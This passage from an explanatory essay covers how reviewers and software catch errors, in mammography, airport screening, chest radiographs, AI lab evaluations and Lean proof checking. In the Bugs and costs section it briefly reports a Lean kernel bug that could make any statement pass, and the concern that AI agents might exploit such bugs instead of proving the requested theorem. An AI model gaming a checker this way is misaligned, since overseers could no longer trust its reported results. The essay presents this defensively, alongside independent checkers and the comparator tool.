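| 1 | Cancer Present | None |
| 2 | Cancer Likely | None |
| 3 | Cancer Present | Cancer Absent |
| 4 | Cancer Likely | Cancer Not Likely |

The first group missed the fewest cancers, and the groups did not differ in false alarms. Students who saw a message on every image missed more cancers overall, and the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider for them. An explicit all-clear therefore seems to mislead people more than the absence of a message does. However, the second group missed more of the cancers that the program had flagged than of those it hadn't, which doesn't fit this account and which Patterson and Kunar can't explain. The experiment also had no group without messages, so it doesn't show whether even the best wording was better than no message.

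If the result carries over to AI assistants, a summary that marks its doubtful sentences would be safer than one that also puts a green tick beside all the others. Telling people that the software is fallible may help as well. Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on marks when they believed the program was less accurate. (A similar warning hardly helped the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment.)

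### Planting known errors

Planting known errors in a reviewer's ordinary work can measure what share of errors the reviewer catches. Airports routinely do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then shows the screener a message that the threat was artificial.

Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%, and also find 14 real ones. If the real errors are just as easy to find, there were about

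14 / 0.7 = 20

of them, and 6 are still there. If reviewers catch real errors only half as often as seeded ones, there were about 40, and 26 are still there. The seeded errors can't show which of these estimates is right.

Measuring one person's catch rate takes many seeded errors. Someone who finds 14 of 20 could have a true catch rate from 48% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval). With 140 of 200, the range narrows to 63–76%, but seeding 200 errors at one per working day would take most of a year. The test of coding agents' permission requests used only one dangerous command per person, so it could estimate the group's catch rate but not any individual's.

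Seeding might also raise the catch rate by making errors less rare, but the experiments on rare targets suggest that this would take many planted errors. For the assistant that makes an error in 10 of 1,000 outputs, someone would have to plant errors in 490 of the sound outputs to bring the share with errors to 50%. If the Boston miss rates applied again (30% for rare errors, 12% for common ones), reviewers would then catch about 1.8 more of the 10 real errors. They would also miss about 59 of the planted ones, which software would have to remove before anyone used the outputs.

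A few seeded errors are enough to measure how often reviewers miss errors, but may do little to change how often they expect errors to occur. The Boston radiologists had a miss rate of 30% even though the added cases had roughly tripled the share of cancers at their clinic. Airport screeners, unlike the Boston radiologists, are told about each artificial threat they miss, and that feedback could keep them alert.

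### Whether seeded errors resemble real ones

Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded errors instead of getting better at finding real ones. This could easily have happened in Kunar's experiments, where all the pasted cancers came from four originals and each student saw each original about 25 times per condition. Airport screeners could similarly get used to a stock of threat pictures. The Boston researchers avoided the problem by adding mammograms of real cancers.

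An experimenter can plant an omission in an AI summary by deleting a sentence, but this would probably overstate how often reviewers catch real omissions. The deleted sentence contains something the assistant considered worth including. Real omissions are things it overlooked or thought unimportant, and a reviewer may well make the same mistake. It would be better to reuse omissions found in earlier audits, though these include only the ones the auditors noticed.

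A test also needs to include work without errors, to measure false alarms. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes a protocol with this control for testing how AI systems judge scientific results. The tester takes a set of laboratory results that an instructor has verified, makes a copy with one fact changed, and has the system evaluate each version in a separate conversation.

Lavinda tried the protocol on the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, using five flawed versions and one sound version of a student experiment that turns cyclohexene into adipic acid. When asked only to evaluate the results, the model caught three of the five errors. When the user added that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without saying what, it caught all five. It also raised doubts about the sound version but kept the correct calculation.

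In one of the versions where the model missed the error at first, the results gave 2.75 litres of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 millilitres. The model accepted this, concluded that the other main ingredient had limited the reaction, and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. It still gave 51.2% after it noticed the wrong unit, when the correct figure was about 55.5%. Lavinda therefore scores finding an error and repairing it separately. A test of lawyers would need to do the same, because errors can be found but not fully repaired, as with the half-corrected citations in the Delaware brief.

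The trial shows how the protocol works, but it doesn't establish how good the model is, because Lavinda ran each version once and judged all the answers alone, and some of the flawed versions changed more than one thing. All five errors were wrong statements, so the trial did not test omissions. Researchers could use the same design to test people, as long as nobody sees both versions of the same case.

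### A second search for omissions

Software can also look for omissions after a person has finished. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial system on images and reports from two Dutch hospitals. One program looked for abnormalities in the image, and another picked out those mentioned in the radiologist's report. The system flagged a case if the first program found an abnormality that the report did not mention. A radiologist employed by the software's maker reviewed every flag and passed on those that seemed important, and the hospitals' own radiologists made the final decision.

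| Stage | Chest radiographs |
|---|---|
| Compared with the finished report | 25,104 |
| Flagged by the system | 5,289 |
| Kept by the company's radiologist | 47 |
| Confirmed by the hospitals' radiologists | 35 |

That is about 151 flags for each confirmed miss. But the company's radiologist needed only about 3 seconds per flag and finished in under 5 hours, or roughly 8 minutes per confirmed miss. One of the 35 confirmed misses was in a patient with ovarian cancer whose radiograph a radiologist had reported as normal. The system highlighted a spot in the right lung, and a CT scan confirmed that the cancer had spread there.

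The check is quick because each flag points to one place in the image. PRAIM's safety net has the same advantage, and raised about 11 alerts for each cancer. Topff and colleagues' system also runs after radiologists have signed the report, so it can't distract them during their first reading. However, these radiologists read the images before the study, and they might search less carefully if they knew a second search would follow.

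Many of the false flags came from the way radiologists write. Software that compares lists will flag a report as incomplete if it mentions "known extensive disease" without listing every abnormality. In a random sample of flagged cases, 18% of the reports contained vague phrases like this. Other flags were mistakes by the AI or concerned details that didn't matter.

The study doesn't measure what share of misses the system caught. Nobody re-examined the 19,815 radiographs without a flag, or the 5,242 flags that the company's radiologist dismissed. That radiologist kept fewer than one flag in a hundred, and people tend to overlook targets that rare. Topff and colleagues conclude that hospital radiologists missed very few important abnormalities, but the study shows only that this process found very few. Two earlier studies that they cite found important misses in 2.4% and 11.3% of radiographs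 reported as normal. Differences in how researchers chose the images and defined a miss could explain much of that gap.

The system could flag only seven kinds of finding, including lung nodules, collapsed lungs and broken ribs. A short list keeps the number of flags manageable but leaves everything else unchecked. A similar system for AI summaries could compare the summary with the record for a fixed set of items, such as allergies, current medicines and recent operations. It would have a good chance of catching the missing penicillin allergy, but it wouldn't notice if the summary left out a patient's remark that a tablet makes them dizzy, unless side effects were on the list.

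### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. Lean is a programming language in which people can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If a step is missing, either the check fails or Lean lists the gap as an unproved assumption. A program can catch omissions in a proof as well as wrong statements because the rules of logic determine when a proof is complete. There are no such rules for a medical summary.

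When Lean checks a proof, people still have to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short piece of Lean code seems to state the same thing, but it omits the condition that the numbers be positive. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false.

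This omission is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. Adding a condition that no numbers can meet would be more dangerous, because the statement would then be trivially true and Lean would accept a short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

### How much people still have to read

When a theorem's statement is short and uses well-known definitions, people have very little to check. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof within a day.

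The statement of the hypothesis was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people ran the code successfully, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

Other statements take far more work to verify. According to Xena, one Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. In a proof by the company Axiom, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

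Xena considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that this statement is correct, because a mistake in the definitions would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. For instance, if the list left out one of the groups, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false. But if a definition were too broad and included groups that don't belong, the claim would still be true, though weaker than mathematicians intended. A proof is therefore better evidence against some mistakes in a statement than against others.

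### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error in one had invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two used.

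About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. All three withdrawals trace back to a single sign error, the kind of mistake Lean should catch. But the withdrawals are hardly evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable, because 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a single error was more likely than not to be in one of those.

The code also doesn't always cover a manuscript's main claim. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved every main result, but readers could easily assume it did, just as they might assume that a source link supports a whole sentence when it supports only part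 of it.

### Bugs and costs

Proof checkers can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes one, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) reports that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. This led some people to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has seen agents try this only when someone told them to. Lean's developers have nevertheless encouraged more independent checkers, and Breitner built one with a formal proof that it is correct.

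The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that might be deceptive, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A person first writes the theorem in a file that they trust. The tool then uses several checkers to test whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. Because the person decides what the theorem should be before seeing the AI's work, they can't be misled by a plausible statement that leaves something out, though they can still make a mistake when writing the theorem.

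Formal proofs used to take experts a great deal of time, but AI has greatly reduced the effort. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. Very large proofs also need powerful computers. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.

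Outside mathematics, mechanical checking works only for requirements that someone can state exactly. A simple program can confirm that a summary includes every entry in the hospital's allergy list, but not that it includes everything important, because nobody knows how to define "important" precisely enough. Even the allergy check wouldn't have helped our doctor if the penicillin allergy appeared only in an old admission note.
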